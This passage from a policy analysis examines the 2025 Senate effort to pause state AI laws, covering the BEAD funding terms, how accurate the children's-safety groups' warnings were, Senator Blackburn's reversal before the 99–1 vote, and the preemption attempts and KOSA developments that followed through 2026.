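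The sum equaled about 1.2% of the original program, by Cantwell's calculation. If the government had divided it in the same proportions as the original grants, Utah, with $317 million, would have received less than $4 million more. A state that valued its AI laws had little reason to accept the money. The coalition predicted on June 30 that many states would "likely opt out", which is hard to reconcile with its warning in the same letter that the proposal threatened safeguards "in all fifty states".

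As Arnold and Bullock read the text, a state that accepted the extra money could also have lost its original grant if it broke the pause, even unintentionally. Cruz's office did not deny this. Neenan (2025) reported on June 30, in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, that the office said only that states could not lose existing funds unless they had taken the extra money. On Utah's figures, a state might have risked $317 million to gain $4 million. Even a sympathetic Commerce Department could not have removed the legal risk. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that companies could probably use the pause as a defense whenever a state sued them.

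For states that declined the new money, the danger was more speculative. Cantwell feared that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the money. States still needed federal approval before they could spend their grants, and the Center for American Progress noted that Lutnick's department had already revoked its approval of three states' plans. Arnold and Bullock wrote that the department could also withdraw a grant for poor performance, then award the money again on the condition that the state accept the moratorium.

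These were reasonable fears about how officials might use their power, but they would have come true only if the department had coerced states that Cruz had publicly promised to leave alone. The threat to existing grants mainly gave states a reason to refuse the new money, and a state that refused it would have kept its laws.

### How accurate was "wipe out"?

In May, the coalition claimed that the House text would wipe out "all existing and future state AI laws". This was close to true for laws that singled out AI and carried civil penalties, but false for criminal provisions and for laws that helped companies deploy AI. It was probably also false for some laws on states' own use of AI, which Haykel thought the moratorium would not affect. The claim was a considerable exaggeration as applied to state protections for children, because most of these did not single out AI.

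The June 5 version came closest to the claim, since it no longer exempted criminal laws.

By June 27, even the coalition's softer wording, "virtually all" state AI laws, was out of date. The provision could have wiped out virtually all AI-specific laws in states that took the money, but none in states that didn't. The June 30 letter, which Fairplay did not sign, described the Blackburn-Cruz text more accurately, warning that it would "endanger" states' ability to enforce their laws and lead to litigation.

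Fairplay's December statement, *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025), gave a narrower account than its earlier letters. It offered two examples of laws the proposal "would have" preempted, those on addictive algorithms and those on children's data. These match the vulnerable parts of Vermont's law, but the proposal's text supported at most "might have." The statement did not mention laws on AI companions, for which Fairplay had the stronger case.

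## Did the campaign bring about the 99–1 vote, and did the result last?

The children's groups probably helped defeat the moratorium, but Senator Blackburn was also under pressure from several other sources. The moratorium might well have survived if she had kept her deal with Cruz. Almost every senator voted to remove it, but only once it had clearly lost. By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden state AI laws, although the Trump administration kept trying to limit them.

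### From the deal to the vote

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Axios noted that even if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would have to join them. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed it, according to Nguyen's hour-by-hour account for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Blackburn's agreement with Cruz on Sunday, June 29, therefore seemed to secure the moratorium. Cruz later told the Senate that President Trump had called the agreement "terrific".

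Opposition grew on Monday, June 30. The coalition attacked the burden test in a letter, and Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment to remove the whole clause. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*. Davis called the compromise "worse than the original", and the two men spent the day urging listeners to contact their senators.

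Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on the show that Blackburn had abandoned the deal. She confirmed it about two hours later, saying the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At about 9 p.m. she filed her own amendment to remove the clause, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also lists Markey and Collins among the senators who offered it.

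Collins's support was important because it gave opponents of the clause a 51st vote. The 47 members of the Democratic caucus and three other Republicans, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul, made only 50, and a tie would have left the clause in the bill.

EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) puts the vote at around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, but the Congressional Record lists it under June 30, the day the session began. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz voted with her, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing the moratorium. Tillis had just announced his retirement and opposed the wider budget bill, but neither fact explains his vote to keep the moratorium.

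### Who changed Blackburn's mind?

The best evidence that the children's groups influenced the result comes from Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, Washington director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wrote the following week that Blackburn's reversal "appears to have been sparked by" the June 30 letter, and that she left the deal when Cruz would not remove the burden test. The timing and her statement's emphasis on children are consistent with his account. But Zweifel-Keegan did not cite anyone in Blackburn's office, so he may have inferred this himself.

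Even if he was right, Fairplay's part was indirect. Fairplay had not signed that letter, although ParentsSOS, which it co-founded, had. Blackburn had shared the June 27 letter, which Fairplay did help lead, but she still made her deal with Cruz.

In the Senate, Blackburn first expressed regret that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and House members who had raised concerns. She then argued that the states were the ones "protecting children in the virtual space". Six days later, in the article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) pointed out that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium.

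Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Their opposition made it difficult to present the moratorium's critics as left-wing. Cruz still tried, blaming China, Governor Gavin Newsom and "radical leftwing groups", among others. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that he did not mention the Republican state officials. He did name Randi Weingarten, whose union, the American Federation of Teachers, had signed both June coalition letters.

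The House members also had leverage, because the Republican majority was so small that a few defections could have defeated Trump's main legislation. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She said on June 3 that she would vote against it if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it.

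Tennessee's law protecting artists' voices explains why Blackburn first opposed the moratorium. Axios named her support for the state's AI laws as one of her two main motives, along with her long effort to pass children's online safety laws. The Tennessee law is a weaker explanation for her change of mind on Monday, because Sunday's text already listed laws on voice and likeness among its exemptions. However, the burden test threatened those laws as much as children's laws.

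Nguyen's sources, Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, gave Bannon and Davis all the credit. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, also said events had gone much as the two men described. Bannon's early announcement is good evidence he was in touch with Blackburn that day, but it doesn't show he persuaded her. Her spokesperson disputed that he had, and both men had an obvious interest in claiming the victory.

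They may have had more influence on other Republicans. The moratorium had support from White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Lobbyists hoped that Trump would publicly endorse the compromise, which would have pressured loyal Republicans to vote for it. Davis said he had urged administration officials not to support it. Trump stayed silent through the night, but the only evidence linking his silence to Davis's calls is Davis's own account.

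These explanations are compatible. The coalition identified the flaw in the text that Blackburn probably could not accept, while the governors and the populists made it easier for a Republican to act on it. There is no evidence that Fairplay's own work changed a particular senator's vote.

### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had reason to exaggerate, but Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* also reported momentum behind the compromise. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the known opponents would have had 50 votes even with Collins, one short of the number needed to remove the clause.

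Once Blackburn and Collins opposed the moratorium, Republicans had little to gain from defending it. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The 99 senators who voted to remove the clause therefore included some who still liked the idea. One was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, who saw a moratorium as a way to force Congress to write its own rules and apparently favored one that lasted only until the end of Trump's term.

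The amendment's main sponsors were open to federal AI rules. Blackburn wanted states to remain free to make their own laws only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA. Cantwell said the vote would allow senators to work together on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, concluded that it failed because of its drafting and the attempt to fit it into a budget bill, and that the vote did not show near-universal opposition to a ban on state AI laws.

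### The cost to KOSA

The victory seemed likely to hurt Fairplay's main federal bill, KOSA, because Blackburn, its lead Republican sponsor, had just broken an agreement with the chairman of the committee that handled it. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her reversal had "frozen whatever momentum was left". Zweifel-Keegan also thought KOSA was now much less likely to advance before the congressional term ended. Both mentioned other obstacles, and House Republican leaders already objected to how the bill treated online content.

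The damage was not permanent. On June 29, 2026, the House overwhelmingly passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which included the House's version of KOSA, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. In August, Cruz's committee approved the Senate's version, which kept its requirement of reasonable care, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026).

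By then the main obstacle to KOSA was that the House and Senate disagreed over how strong it should be. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, had called the House version "dead in the Senate". The chambers are not known to have reached a final agreement. The fight over the moratorium may have delayed KOSA in 2025, but it does not explain this dispute.

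### New attempts to limit state laws

Opponents of the moratorium expected it to return. In July 2025, Fairplay, Common Sense, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and NCOSE led a letter to congressional leaders opposing its revival through legislation or the administration's planned AI strategy. More than 170 organizations and individuals, including ParentsSOS, signed. They welcomed federal action to protect children but wrote that it "must not come at the expense of states' constitutional authority".

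By November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were again looking for support. Congress did not enact the preemption language, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

The order told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over for uses other than building networks. This revived part of Cruz's approach without a vote in Congress. Fairplay opposed the order. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

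The administration continued to seek limits on state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI act would be invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

None of these measures was a statute, but states still had reason to be cautious. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's act in court. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the original's safety and testing requirements. The Senate vote had preserved Colorado's power to regulate AI, but it did not guarantee that the state would keep its original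 rules.

### Would Fairplay trade state laws for a federal one?

On June 4, 2026, Golin criticized the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Golin objected that it did nothing about several harms that chatbots had already caused children, including suicide and sexual exploitation, and that it encouraged schools to use unproven AI.

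In Fairplay's statement, Golin said that to go forward, the bill needed stronger protections for children, should not promote untested AI in schools, and "cannot restrict states' ability" to protect children from AI. He did not offer to accept limits on the states in return for stronger protections in the bill.

Within a week, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, age verification rules, and a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Blackburn was leading the work on the text. Her role was consistent with her 2025 position that states should be free to act until Congress passed laws like KOSA, but it conflicted with the principle in Fairplay's July letter. Fairplay is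 not known to have responded to the offer.

Its statements on the KIDS Act suggest that it would have objected. The House bill did not require platforms to design their products to prevent and reduce harm, a duty of care that Fairplay considered essential. But parents in ParentsSOS wrote that it created "a federal floor", a minimum standard that left states free to pass stronger laws. Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026) welcomed a consensus that online safety legislation "should not preempt state law in any way". After the bill passed, Fairplay (2026) still called the vote "a valuable step forward" and promised to keep pressing for a duty of care.

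The White House was offering a slightly different choice. KOSA has never required Fairplay to accept much loss of state power. The version that the Senate passed in 2024 would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with it, and would have let states give minors greater protection. The White House package would have added a separate limit on state AI laws. Golin's condition concerned states' ability to protect children, so he could perhaps accept preemption of other AI laws, such as those on how developers test their most advanced models.

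The FRONTIER Act, a later bill by Obernolte and Trahan, comes closer to that arrangement. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave protections for minors in place. In November, Trahan proposed going further by letting any state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one. Fairplay has no known position on either version.

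Such a bill would have to wait for a new Congress. In September 2026 no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and preemption had made the Obernolte-Trahan bill unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could still veto it. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
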